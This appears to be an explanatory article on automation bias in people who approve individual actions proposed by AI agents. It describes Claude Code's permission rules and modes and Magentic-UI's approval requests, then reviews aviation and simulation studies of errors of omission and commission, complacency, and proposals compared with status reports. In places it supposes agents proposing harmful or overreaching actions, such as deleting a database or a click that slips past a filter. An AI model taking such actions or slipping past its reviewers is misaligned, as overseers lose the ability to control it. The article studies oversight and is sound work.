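# Automation Bias and Human Approval of Single Actions Proposed by AI Agents

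## Approving one action at a time: how it works and what can go wrong

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that carries out a task by taking steps itself, such as running commands, sending messages or buying things. Some of those steps can delete files, spend money or expose private data, so developers often make the agent stop and ask a person for permission before taking a step. This message is called an approval request or permission prompt, and the step awaiting permission is the proposed action. The person who answers is the reviewer, often the same person who gave the agent its task.

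Approving actions one at a time protects people only if the reviewer forms a view of each proposed action. Automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of finding and weighing evidence oneself, is a long-standing reason to doubt that reviewers do this. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes people with this bias as accepting a system's suggestions even when those suggestions are wrong. An approval request gives the reviewer a finished suggestion and asks for a yes or a no, so the reviewer may repeat the machine's judgement instead of adding their own.

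### One request from start to finish

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, can read and edit files in a programmer's project and run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). Suppose a programmer asks it to fix a bug. The agent edits some code, and its next step is to run the project's tests. The model writes a tool call, which contains the name of a tool (here Bash, the shell) and its arguments (here the command `npm test`). The tool call is only text, and the command doesn't run until a separate program executes it.

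That program first runs the call through a series of checks. According to Anthropic, each check can settle the call, send it to a person or pass it on. Some of the checks are deny, ask and allow rules. The program reads them in that order and applies the first match, so a broad ban on a family of commands overrides a narrower permission within it. Anthropic notes that the program, not the model, enforces these rules, so instructions in the conversation can change what the agent attempts but not what the program allows. If no rule covers `npm test` and the session is in Manual mode, the program holds the command and asks the programmer to approve it.

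The request shows the title "Bash command", a description ("Run the test suite"), the command itself and the question "Do you want to proceed?" The programmer can answer yes, yes and don't ask again for commands that begin with `npm test`, yes and switch the session to auto mode, or no. Two of the three yes answers also reduce the number of later requests. The "don't ask again" answer saves a rule that normally applies to future sessions anywhere in the same code repository, so one keystroke can approve hundreds of test runs that nobody will review individually.

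If the programmer approves the command, it runs. If the programmer denies it and types a comment, the agent receives the comment as the reason for the denial and keeps working. A denial without a comment usually ends the agent's turn. Programmers can deny a command because it is dangerous or because they want a change, such as a different test script, and a simple count of denials includes both kinds.

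An approval request gives the reviewer little information. The command `npm test` runs whatever script the project's configuration file lists under that name, so the request doesn't show the code that will run. This hardly matters for a routine test run. But the right answer to a request to delete a directory may depend on whether the agent created that directory ten minutes ago or the programmer's colleague created it last year, which the text of the command doesn't show. Mitchell and colleagues, whose paper argues that current agents wear down the people overseeing them, write that to answer well, the reviewer has to assess each decision as an expert in the task would, guard against unintended outcomes, and keep track of the agent's plan, current state and earlier actions. They argue that present interfaces do not support that much mental work, and that the reviewer is also trying to get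 their own task done.

### Which actions reach the reviewer

Agents take many actions without asking a person for approval. Claude Code does not ask before running a fixed set of read-only commands, such as listing a directory or searching a file. For other actions, whether it asks depends on the session's mode. In Manual mode, it asks before most file edits, shell commands and network connections. In auto mode, a second model, a classifier, reviews actions instead of the person. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Enterprise plans start in Manual mode, but auto mode is now the built-in default on Pro, Max and Team plans, so many subscribers must change modes to review actions themselves.

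Other developers sort actions differently. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a research prototype from Microsoft that browses the web, runs code and handles files. Its developers label every type of action by whether a person could undo it. Uploading a file is labelled always irreversible, so the system asks the user to approve or reject it. Scrolling a page is labelled never irreversible and goes ahead at once. Clicking a button falls in between because it might open a menu or complete a purchase. For such actions, a language model judges whether the user needs to be asked.

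So in both systems the reviewer sees only what software has selected. If the filter lets a harmful click through as harmless, the reviewer gets no chance to stop it, and the mistake won't show up in any record of how well the reviewer answered. Good reviewer performance therefore doesn't guarantee that the whole system is safe, or vice versa.

### The scale of automation

The idea of a machine that proposes and a person who approves is much older than language models. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Their report is the usual source for a ten-level scale that runs from fully manual work to a computer that ignores the person altogether. Later authors condensed the original three-page table into roughly this list:

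| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person decides and does everything |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out that option if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then carries it out |
| 7 | Carries it out, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Carries it out and informs the person only if asked |
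| 9 | Carries it out and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person |

An approval request is at level 5, but a single session with a coding agent moves up and down the scale. The first `npm test` is at level 5. After the programmer chooses "don't ask again", later test runs are closer to level 7, because the command runs first and the programmer can read about it afterwards.

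Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, criticise how engineers have used the scale, and two of their points apply to approval requests. The first is that later researchers stretched the scale to cover whole activities, although Sheridan and Verplank's title restricted their table to "a single elemental decisive step". An agent's task may contain dozens of steps, and a person who approves each one at level 5 has not necessarily approved the overall result. For example, ten harmless-looking edits can add up to a change that the programmer would have refused if they had seen it whole.

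The other criticism is that a higher number doesn't always mean the machine has more power. Johnson and colleagues consider a case where the computer filters the options and the person has no other way to find out what they were. The person still formally chooses, but the computer has already made much of the choice. Level 5 goes further by showing the reviewer only one option. The request to run `npm test` includes no alternatives and no estimate of the model's confidence in its choice. In analyzing a similar arrangement, Johnson and colleagues list the reasoning behind the decision and a confidence level among the things that a person approving an action relies on the computer to provide. The reviewer can stop the command by refusing approval, but how useful that power is depends on what they know from other sources.

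### Approval, veto and monitoring

People often use "human in the loop" for any arrangement in which a person could stop the machine, but these arrangements can differ in what happens if the person does nothing.

When approval is required, the agent doesn't act until the reviewer answers. A programmer who goes to lunch comes back to a waiting request and an agent that has made no progress. Under a veto, which is level 6, the action goes ahead when the time runs out, so a harmful action can get through because the reviewer is away or slow. This is the main argument for approval, and it is a good one, but it only covers the reviewer who doesn't answer. A reviewer who approves without reading gets the same result as one who lets the veto period expire, except that the approval is recorded as a deliberate decision.

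A person can also monitor an agent as it works and interrupt if something looks wrong. Magentic-UI offers this alongside its approval requests. The interface shows the agent's actions as they happen, and the user can pause the work at any point or take over the browser. Nothing on the screen marks when a decision is due, so the person has to notice the problem unprompted and in time. Approval requests point to a particular action and hold it until the person decides, but they interrupt the person repeatedly, mostly for actions that turn out to be fine.

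Approving a plan differs from approving a single action. Magentic-UI shows the user a list of intended steps before it starts, and the user can edit the list before accepting it. This is a useful check on the agent's direction, but the user is approving a description written before the agent has run any commands, clicked anything or met any obstacles.

### Four outcomes and two error rates

A proposed action is either right or wrong, and the reviewer either allows or denies it. "Wrong" here includes harmful actions and overreach, meaning actions that go beyond what the user's task called for.

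| | Reviewer allows | Reviewer denies |
|---|---|---|
| Right proposal | Useful work goes ahead | False denial: useful work stops |
| Wrong or harmful proposal | False approval: the mistake goes ahead | The reviewer prevents the mistake |

The false approval rate is the share of wrong or harmful proposals that the reviewer allows, and the false denial rate is the share of right proposals that the reviewer denies. The approval rate is the share of all proposals that the reviewer allows. It can be calculated from a log of yes and no answers, but calculating the other two rates also requires knowing which proposals were wrong or harmful. Researchers can know this in an experiment by planting harmful proposals themselves. In ordinary use, someone would have to go back and check.

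Suppose an agent makes 1,000 proposals, of which 10 are harmful, and the reviewer allows 970 and denies 30. The denials may include all 10 harmful proposals or none of them. The table compares these two cases with one in which the reviewer allows everything.

| Reviewer | Harmful proposals denied | Right proposals denied | False approval rate | False denial rate | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
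| Allows 970, catches every harmful one | 10 | 20 | 0% | 2.0% | 980 |
| Allows 970, catches none | 0 | 30 | 100% | 3.0% | 960 |
| Allows all 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 990 |

The first two reviewers both approve 97% of proposals, but one blocks every harmful proposal and the other blocks none. Their false denial rates are only one percentage point apart, so the programmer could hardly tell them apart by how often they block good work. A reviewer who denied 30 proposals at random would miss all 10 harmful ones about three times in four.

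In the last column, the reviewer who allows everything gives the most correct answers, 990 out of 1,000, more than the one who stops every harmful action. This happens because harmful proposals are rare and a plain count of correct answers treats all errors as equally bad. If allowing one harmful action is worse than two needless denials, the reviewer who caught all 10 has done better than the one who allowed everything. Deleting a database, for example, is much worse than delaying two test runs.

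A high approval rate for a coding agent's proposals can result from careful review or from no review at all, so it doesn't prove carelessness. If 10 of 1,000 proposals are harmful, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99% of them. The false approval rate is also hard to estimate from so few harmful proposals. With only 10, each one the reviewer catches or misses changes the rate by ten percentage points, so a reliable estimate needs many more harmful cases than a single programmer is likely to see in a week.

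A better test compares how often the reviewer allows harmful proposals with how often they allow correct ones. For the reviewer who caught every harmful proposal, the rates are 0% and 98%. For someone who denies 3% of requests at random, both rates are about 97% over the long run, and for someone who always says yes, both are 100%. When the two rates are equal, the reviewer's answers provide no information about which actions are harmful.

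Even a wide gap between the figures doesn't show that the reviewer used their own judgement. A reviewer who denies only the commands that another program has marked in red will catch and miss the same things as that program.

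## Automation bias: evidence from the cockpit

People who rely on a program's warnings, like the reviewer who denies only what is marked in red, can act on false warnings and miss problems the program doesn't flag. Psychologists measured both kinds of mistake in aviation in the 1990s. By then computers monitored engines, fuel and navigation on many airliners, but pilots could still check the computers' readings against other instruments.

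The worry predates those experiments. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the cognitive psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating most of a job makes the rest of it harder. The operator still has to do whatever the designers couldn't automate, along with the tiring work of watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Operators get less practice because the machine does the routine work, but they need their skills for rare emergencies. Bainbridge concluded that people who run highly automated systems need more training.

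Later work supports part of this. Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots' Performance* (2014) reported on a study in which pilots who relied too much on automation could lose the thinking skills they need in unexpected situations. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found a narrower loss. They trained 56 engineering students to run a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, gave most of them an automated aid, and then took it away. Students who had made the repairs themselves got better at managing faults by hand, but those whose aid had made the repairs did not. All the groups kept getting better at diagnosing faults, including those whose aid had supplied the diagnosis.

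Bainbridge was concerned with people who can no longer step in. Automation bias also affects people who still have the skill and the instruments but act on the machine's output without checking it.

### Errors of omission and commission

Kathleen Mosier, an aviation psychologist, says in a profile for the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society that she and a collaborator coined the term "automation bias". She developed the idea with Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) uses the term for errors that people make when automated cues become a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The heuristic, or mental shortcut, is to treat the computer's message as the answer when it is only one piece of evidence.

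An error of omission happens when a person misses a problem because the machine didn't alert them to it. In 1985 a China Airlines jet lost power in one engine, and the autopilot compensated by lowering the left wing, which hid the problem from the crew. When the crew disengaged the autopilot, the aircraft rolled to the right, dropped steeply and was extensively damaged.

An error of commission happens when a person follows a wrong recommendation even though other evidence contradicts it. For example, a pilot might shut down a healthy engine because a warning computer reports a fire, even though the engine's gauges show normal readings. A person supervising a coding agent makes an error of commission by approving a harmful command. They make an error of omission if no approval request mentions a backup and they therefore fail to notice that the agent never backed up a database.

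Mosier and Skitka define the bias in terms of errors, but the habit behind those errors exists even when nothing goes wrong. A pilot who never looks at the engine gauges makes no mistake on a flight where the warning computer is right. To measure the bias, researchers therefore have to make the aid fail and see what people do.

### The false engine fire

Mosier and colleagues tested pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the traditional dials. The pilots flew simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed without warning and sometimes gave false information. One false message reported an engine fire, and all of the pilots who received it shut the engine down. Yet in interviews the same pilots insisted that they would only reduce an engine's power to idle in response to such a message, not shut it down.

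Their memories were also unreliable. According to Mosier and colleagues, pilots explaining their decisions tended to "remember" cues that they would have expected to see but that had not been there. (Telling pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference.)

The fire result comes from a single event. Ignoring a real fire could destroy the aircraft, so a pilot might reasonably act on a warning that is probably false. But caution doesn't explain the false memories, because a pilot who knowingly shut down an engine as a precaution, on the strength of one message, would have no reason to recall supporting evidence. These memories also make asking people afterwards a poor way to find out whether they checked. A reviewer may sincerely but wrongly report having looked at a command and found it fine.

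### The same task with and without an aid

The pilot experiment can't show how many problems the pilots would have missed without automation. Skitka, Mosier and their NASA colleague Mark Burdick addressed this by giving two groups of students the same task and only one group an automated aid. Skitka gives the details in *Automation*, her final report to NASA.

Eighty undergraduates used a desktop program that imitates the monitoring and tracking work of flying an airliner. Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol lined up with a moving target, pressed a button when a map showed they had passed certain points, and responded when gauges moved into a red zone. The eight sessions, each about eight minutes long, included 100 events that needed attention. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do.

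The aid worked properly on 88 of the 100 events. On six it gave no message, which created chances for errors of omission. On the other six it gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. The researchers told the aided students that the aid could make both kinds of mistake and that the instruments were always right. When asked later, these students all remembered that the instruments were accurate.

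| Result | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced events missed, out of 6 | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | No instructions to follow |
| Correct responses on the 88 events where the aid worked | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses on all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The aided students missed 41% of the unannounced events, compared with 3% for the unaided students. (Skitka's discussion gives the aided group's accuracy on these events as 65%, but the average she reports works out to 59%.) The aided students also followed about 65% of the wrong instructions. Only one student followed none of them, and 23% followed all six.

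These students underestimated the aid. On average they estimated that it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. So people can doubt a machine and still follow its instructions. Students who said the aid had let them off-load responsibility, or had made them more accurate, tended to make more errors of both kinds. But they answered those questions after the task, so their answers may describe how they had worked rather than explain it.

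Overall, the aid still helped if all mistakes are equally serious. The aided group gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where the aid worked and about 6 fewer on the 12 where it failed, a net gain of about 5. But if a mistake on one of the 12 is more than about 1.8 times as serious as a mistake on one of the 88, the students without the aid did better. In a cockpit, the mistakes people make when the aid fails may well be the more serious ones.

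Accounts of the experiment have often reported only the results that count against the aid. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), the journal version, states in its abstract that people without automation outperformed people with a very reliable but imperfect aid. The NASA report's figures support this for the events where the aid failed, but not for the session as a whole. *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (Aviation Today, 2000) argues that the performance gap should cause alarm about cockpit design, which is a fair response to the failures but leaves out the events where the aid helped.

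### Does a second person help?

Airliners have two pilots, and having someone else check is an obvious remedy for automation bias. A second pilot might help because two people have twice as many chances to notice a problem, but people often put in less effort when they share responsibility, which psychologists call social loafing. Skitka cites an earlier experiment in which people working in groups of three made more than twice as many errors in spotting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone.

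Skitka's group tested this with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, the "pilot" did the tracking and pressed all the buttons. The "co-pilot" helped watch the screen while doing multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. As before, the aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

Across the whole experiment, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed an average of 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that the pairs were as likely to make both kinds of error as the students who worked alone.

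A miss rate of 1.85 out of 6 is about 31%. If the two members of a pair each missed 31% of events independently, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time. The experiment was probably large enough to detect an improvement of that size, but it could have missed a smaller one. The co-pilots were not a full second check because they were busy with arithmetic. They also watched the same screen and saw the same messages from the aid, so whatever drew the pilot's attention away from the gauges could also have drawn theirs.

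Professional pilots also seem susceptible to automation bias. Skitka reports that it persisted among pilots who flew in two-person crews in a parallel NASA simulation. But that study had no solo pilots for comparison, so it can't show whether having a second pilot reduced the bias.

The student experiment also tested whether training reduced errors. Some students were told that they could check the aid against the instruments, and others were told that they must. Another group was told to check every instruction and also learned about automation bias, including the two kinds of error and how to avoid them. This last group followed an average of 2.59 of the aid's six wrong instructions, compared with 3.31 for those told they must check and 3.84 for those told they could. None of the training reduced errors of omission.

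Half the students also saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid, but this made no measurable difference to either kind of error. This suggests that adding a line such as "check this command carefully" to an approval request may not make it safer. Training about the bias helped, but students who received it still followed 43% of the wrong instructions.

### Complacency

Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its reliability and the stakes warrant. Researchers have usually studied it in people who monitor a machine while doing other work, and automation bias in people who receive advice and have to decide what to do.

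The best-known experiment on complacency is *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh. Participants did flight-like tasks by hand while an automated system monitored the engine readings and occasionally failed. Participants whose system had constant reliability were much worse at noticing its failures than those whose system varied in reliability during the session. The problem arose when they had manual work to do at the same time.

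This finding matters for approval requests because people tend to stop watching a machine closely when it performs steadily and they have other work to do. The machine's average reliability doesn't determine how closely they watch it. A programmer who approves an agent's commands while writing an email is in a similar position to the participants in 1993.

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that missing a failure doesn't prove someone was complacent. An operator with several instruments to watch has to look away from each of them at times, so even someone who checks a reliable machine as often as they should will sometimes be looking elsewhere when it fails. To show complacency, a researcher needs to know how often the person checked and how often they should have, as well as how many failures they missed.

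### One explanation for both

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention explains much of both. People have limited attention and usually more than one task, so when a machine seems able to handle one task, they shift some of their attention to the others. How much they shift depends on their attitudes to automation, the machine's record and how busy they are.

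The machine is usually right, so at first a person who checks it less gets more done and suffers no harm. Each success makes the next check seem less necessary, which strengthens the habit. Psychologists call this "learned carelessness". If the machine then fails to report a problem, the person doesn't notice it and makes an error of omission. If it gives wrong advice, the person follows it and makes an error of commission.

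Experience can also make people trust the machine less. When they catch it in an error, they check it more, and their trust recovers slowly. Manzey and colleagues tested both effects in a further experiment with 88 engineering students and found that the aid's failures influenced them more than a run of correct advice. They also describe earlier experiments with the same life-support simulation, in which people who had never seen the aid fail were more likely to rely on it without checking properly.

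This correction depends on the person noticing the failure. If a reviewer approves a harmful command and nobody discovers the damage for a month, the approval feels like another success, and the reviewer has even less reason to check the next command.

### Not looking, and looking without taking in

According to the attention account, people process less of the evidence. They might never open the relevant display, or they might open it and fail to absorb the information. They might also read the display correctly and decide to believe the aid anyway. All three lead to the same wrong action but call for different remedies.

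Skitka tried to distinguish failing to check the instruments from disbelieving them by giving 70 students a written scenario involving a bang, smoke and an aircraft that had become hard to control. The computer reported a fire in engine 1, but the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. After the researchers made sure that each student understood both messages, the students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the scenario, which varied the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges and the distance to the nearest airport.

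The students showed no overall preference for the computer, as some leaned towards it and others towards the gauges. When one source was more reliable, most of them followed it, whichever it was. Skitka concluded that errors of commission in the flight task probably came from failing to check the instruments rather than from seeing the contradiction and dismissing it.

That conclusion goes further than the experiment allows. The scenario shows that people don't automatically prefer a computer when they have both messages and both reliabilities in front of them, but not what they do in a busy task where nobody makes sure they have understood the gauges.

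Manzey and colleagues tracked which readings participants checked in a life-support simulation. Each reading stayed hidden until the participant clicked on it, and then appeared for ten seconds. An automated aid gave correct diagnoses for some time before giving a wrong one, which 18 participants followed. Seven of them had not opened all the readings they needed to detect the mistake, but the other 11 had.

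Participants who caught the mistake spent longer on each reading when the readings contradicted the aid. Those who missed it spent about as long on each reading as they had when the aid was right. Manzey and colleagues suggest that these people were "looking but not seeing", going through the routine of checking without paying attention to the results.

The extra time could be a result of noticing the mistake rather than the reason for noticing it, because someone who notices a contradiction will stop to study it. The researchers acknowledged that their data were not conclusive. Immediately after participants in the experiment with 88 students acted on a wrong diagnosis, the researchers therefore asked them what they had checked and seen. The results suggested that errors of commission can come from incomplete checking, from inattentive checking and from deliberately discounting evidence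 against the aid.

### A pilot who checks and misreads

Suppose a warning computer reports a fire in engine 1. The pilot looks at the engine gauges, misreads a normal temperature as high, and shuts the engine down. Is this automation bias?

The pilot made an error of commission by following a wrong recommendation that the available evidence contradicted. But by definition, the error counts as automation bias only if the computer's message replaced careful information seeking or processing. The pilot did seek information, so whether this was automation bias depends on why they misread the gauge.

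If the gauge was badly lit and the pilot would have misread it anyway, the computer's message didn't cause the error. Better lighting would help, but training pilots about trust in computers would not. If the pilot glanced at the gauge and misread the temperature as high because the computer had just displayed a fire warning, the pilot relied on the message instead of reading the gauge carefully. This is automation bias even though the pilot checked the gauge.

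We need a comparison group to tell which explanation is right, because one pilot's mistake could fit either. In Manzey and colleagues' experiment, 92.9% of the participants who had no aid diagnosed the same fault correctly. So the fault was not especially hard to identify, and difficulty with the readings can explain only a few of the 18 errors in the aided groups. The aid probably caused most of those errors.

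Modern cockpits make this kind of misreading harder to avoid. Mosier argues in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* that pilots of highly automated aircraft have to shift from intuition towards analysis. They have to work out whether the information on their displays is consistent, and use that to judge whether it matches the world outside. A pilot who glances at one screen can feel they have checked the information without having compared it with the other displays.

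Alberdi (2009) objects to the word "over-reliance" for similar reasons. The word suggests a single fault, trusting the machine too much, when several different processes can lead to the same error. Training people to be less trusting may do little to help someone who checks every reading but no longer takes it in. For approval requests, a record that the reviewer opened a command's details is therefore weak evidence that they judged the command.

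### Limits of the evidence and later results

Many of the exact error rates come from students. Skitka's participants used a desktop program for course credit, and their mistakes put no one in danger. They had little training and no professional habit of cross-checking instruments. On the other hand, they knew that researchers were studying them and that the aid would sometimes fail, which should have made them more careful than people at work.

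Experience seems to reduce automation bias but not eliminate it. In a 1998 comparison, pilots with about 440 hours of flight experience noticed more automation failures than non-pilots, but both groups showed complacency. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, compares Airbus and Boeing and concludes that cockpit interface design can contribute to the bias even in highly trained pilots.

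Each participant also faced few failures. Skitka's students had six chances to make each kind of error, and Manzey and colleagues' analysis of the 18 participants is based on one wrong diagnosis. That is enough to show large differences between groups, but gives only a rough idea of how often any one person would make a mistake.

The failures were also much more common than they would be in practice. Skitka's aid failed on 12% of events, and a cockpit warning system with that failure rate would never enter service. If learned carelessness works as Parasuraman and Manzey describe, people should check even less when failures are rarer. It is reasonable to predict this for a coding agent that proposes one harmful command in a thousand, but experiments with a 12% failure rate don't test the prediction.

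The central finding has held up in other settings. Galster and Parasuraman (2001) found that pilots detected fewer engine malfunctions with a cockpit alerting system than when they monitored the engines themselves. In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (2005), Ulla Metzger and Parasuraman gave experienced air traffic controllers a device that predicted conflicts between aircraft. When the device failed near the end of the simulation, far fewer controllers spotted the conflict than when they had no device.

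The size of the effect has varied much more. Manzey and colleagues describe two earlier experiments on the life-support simulation in which 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. In their own first experiment, participants checked more than 90% of the readings they needed, which was more than the researchers had expected. No single percentage from these studies can serve as the false approval rate for people who review an AI agent's actions.

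## Proposing an action compared with reporting information

The automated aid in Skitka's experiments both reported an event and told the student how to respond. Designers can separate these functions. A status display reports a condition, such as ice on the wing, and leaves the response to the pilot. A command display tells the pilot what to do, such as lower the nose and add power. An approval request is closer to a command display because it proposes an action, although the reviewer can refuse it.

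A person dealing with a problem normally has to work out what is wrong, think of possible responses and compare them. Suppose a coding agent reports that the disk is 97% full. The programmer still has to find out what is taking up the space and what they could safely remove. If the agent instead asks to delete a folder called `build-cache`, the programmer can say yes without doing either. The request also focuses the programmer on whether deleting that folder is acceptable, so they may never ask whether moving last month's log files would be better, or whether the full disk caused the original problem.

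This is a reason to expect wrong proposals to do more damage than wrong reports, but the difference could be small. People can believe a false report as readily as they follow a bad command, and a well-trained pilot who reads "ice on the tail" may go straight to the matching procedure.

### Wrong reports and wrong commands

Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder compared the two kinds of display in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection under Time Pressure and Uncertainty* (2001). Their 27 pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches with icing. Icing suits this comparison because the right response depends on the diagnosis, and a pilot who confuses the two kinds of icing stall makes the situation worse. If ice makes the wing stall, the pilot lowers the nose and adds power. If ice makes the tailplane (the small horizontal wing at the back) stall, the nose can drop suddenly, and the pilot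 has to pull back and raise the flaps.

Nine pilots had a status display, nine had a command display and nine had no aid. Both aided groups handled the icing better than the unaided pilots when the aid was accurate, but worse when it was inaccurate. The drop in performance was especially large with the command display and when the type of icing was unfamiliar. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be the better choice in high-risk work unless designers can assume that the aid is perfectly reliable.

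Reporting the situation reduced the harm from bad advice but didn't remove it. A plausible reason is that a pilot with a status display still has to turn the diagnosis into an action, and may notice while doing so that the diagnosis doesn't fit how the aircraft is handling. A pilot with a command display could make the same comparison, but the task doesn't require it. Flying performance doesn't show whether a pilot made that comparison, or whether the command stopped them from considering another response.

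### Does a proposal narrow the search?

Rerouting a flight around a storm takes longer than responding to ice and has many possible answers, which makes it easier to see what people consider before they decide. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) gave this task to 30 airline pilots who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying.

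All the pilots worked through the same four problems with the same maps and weather displays, and the computer calculated the fuel and time for any route they drew. Ten pilots had to draw every route themselves. Ten could also ask the computer for the shortest route that met limits they set on turbulence and rain. The last ten could do both, and the computer also showed them a suggested route as soon as a problem appeared.

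In one problem, a flight from Portland to the Chicago area had to avoid a line of thunderstorms. In another, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio faced storms scattered over a wide area. The computer automatically suggested a poor route for the San Antonio flight. The route went east, between two severe storms that could grow and merge, because the program treated the weather forecast as certain.

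| Pilots out of 10 who | Drew their own routes | Could ask for a route | Received a suggestion at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portland flight: worked out more than one new route | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Portland flight: chose the computer's route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| San Antonio flight: worked out more than one type of route | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| San Antonio flight: chose the poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |

On the Portland flight, the 20 pilots who could get a route from the computer explored less than the ten who drew their own. Six of those ten stayed further from the storm than the computer's route did. Layton and colleagues attribute this to drawing the route. To choose the next leg, these pilots had to zoom in on a map that showed how close one option came to the forecast storm, which led them to consider that the forecast might be wrong. Of the other 20, 18 looked at the computer's route on the national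 map and decided it was fine. They could have opened the detailed map too, but they had less reason to.

All the routes chosen for the Portland flight were reasonable, so that flight can't show whether people catch a bad proposal. The San Antonio flight can, but its results are less clear-cut. Nine of the ten pilots who received the suggestion automatically worked out more than one type of route, more than in either of the other groups. This count may overstate their effort, because the computer had already drawn one route and they needed to add only one more. All 30 pilots looked at the radar weather, yet four of the ten who received the suggestion still accepted it.

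Several pilots in this group worked out a western route but rejected it because of moderate turbulence near the end. They saw no other good option, so they went back to the computer's route without judging its dangers by the same standard. One of them said afterwards that he would prefer the western route. These pilots did search for alternatives, but they fell back on the computer's proposal when the search went badly. Layton and colleagues therefore call "over-reliance" too shallow an explanation, much as Alberdi did later.

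The gap between four pilots and one is also weaker evidence than it looks. With ten pilots in each group, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about three times in ten if the designs were equally good. People can also reach the same bad answer without a suggestion, as the pilot who chose the eastern route on his own did. He picked each leg by looking only at the next few storms and never compared the two directions as a whole.

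The computer's suggestions were also useful, because a proposal can make up for a poor search even though it can discourage a good one. On a flight from Oakland to Joliet, near Chicago, four of the ten pilots who drew their own routes went south into headwinds, which used about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer. Three pilots in this group never looked at the winds. Only one of the 20 pilots who had the computer's help went south.

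Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, extended the experiment with pilots to 27 airline dispatchers, the ground staff who plan flights with the crew. They concluded that a recommendation shown early in a person's own evaluation can change how the person understands the situation as well as how they compare the alternatives. Having a person make the final decision is the usual safeguard against a limited program, but it is weaker than it appears if the program's suggestion has already shaped that person's view of the problem. Including dispatchers broadens the finding somewhat, but they did the same experiment as the pilots, so the finding still depends heavily on a few storms and one poor route.

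### Reports can steer people too

If proposals cause trouble, designers could offer help that stops short of one. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, tested this with 32 professional pilots who had to choose a diversion airport, meaning somewhere to land when they couldn't reach their destination. Every pilot had a tablet with a table of nearby airports, their runways and weather, and the fuel that would remain on arrival. The researchers divided the pilots into four groups of eight:

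- The baseline group had only the table.
- The recommendation group also saw up to three recommended airports once an emergency began.
- The continuous-support group saw no recommendations. The tablet highlighted possible problems at each airport in yellow or red, and it did so from normal flight onwards, so that pilots could prepare.
- The combined group had the highlights in normal flight and recommendations in the emergency.

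In the scenario that tested over-reliance, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing. The system's top recommendation was Hanover, but the system did not account for the other Hamburg flights that would also divert there and fill the airport. The pilots could have worked this out or asked air traffic control, and the researchers had told them that the system considered nothing outside the table.

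| Group | Chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 |
| Both | 3 of 8 |

Only the recommendation group showed a statistically significant difference from the baseline. The experiment is too small to show that continuous support was safer than recommendations, because the two groups differ by just two pilots. Continuous support also gave pilots more time with the display before the emergency, so any advantage could come from preparation rather than the absence of a recommendation.

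All eight pilots in the recommendation group considered airports they had thought of themselves, but as on the San Antonio flight, having alternatives in mind was not enough to protect them. The two who avoided Hanover had both set the recommendations aside and thought the problem through on their own. In an earlier scenario with a failed engine, the recommendations more strongly influenced where pilots began. All eight pilots in the recommendation group started from the computer's list, while six of the eight with continuous support came up with their own options.

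A display that only reports information can still push people towards an answer through what it highlights. Four pilots in the continuous-support group chose Hanover. The system had marked slightly wet runways in red, including Berlin's. Baseline pilots dismissed the wet runways as minor or didn't mention them. Many pilots who saw the red marks found them hard to ignore, even though they also thought the runways were fine, and one said this was why he had looked at Hanover.

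In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, pilots with recommendations alone were no faster than pilots with continuous support, apparently because they spent the time they had saved on checking the recommendation. Recommendations therefore had no speed advantage that might have justified their risk. Some pilots suggested that the system show its recommendation only after they had made their own choice.

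### Consenting under time pressure

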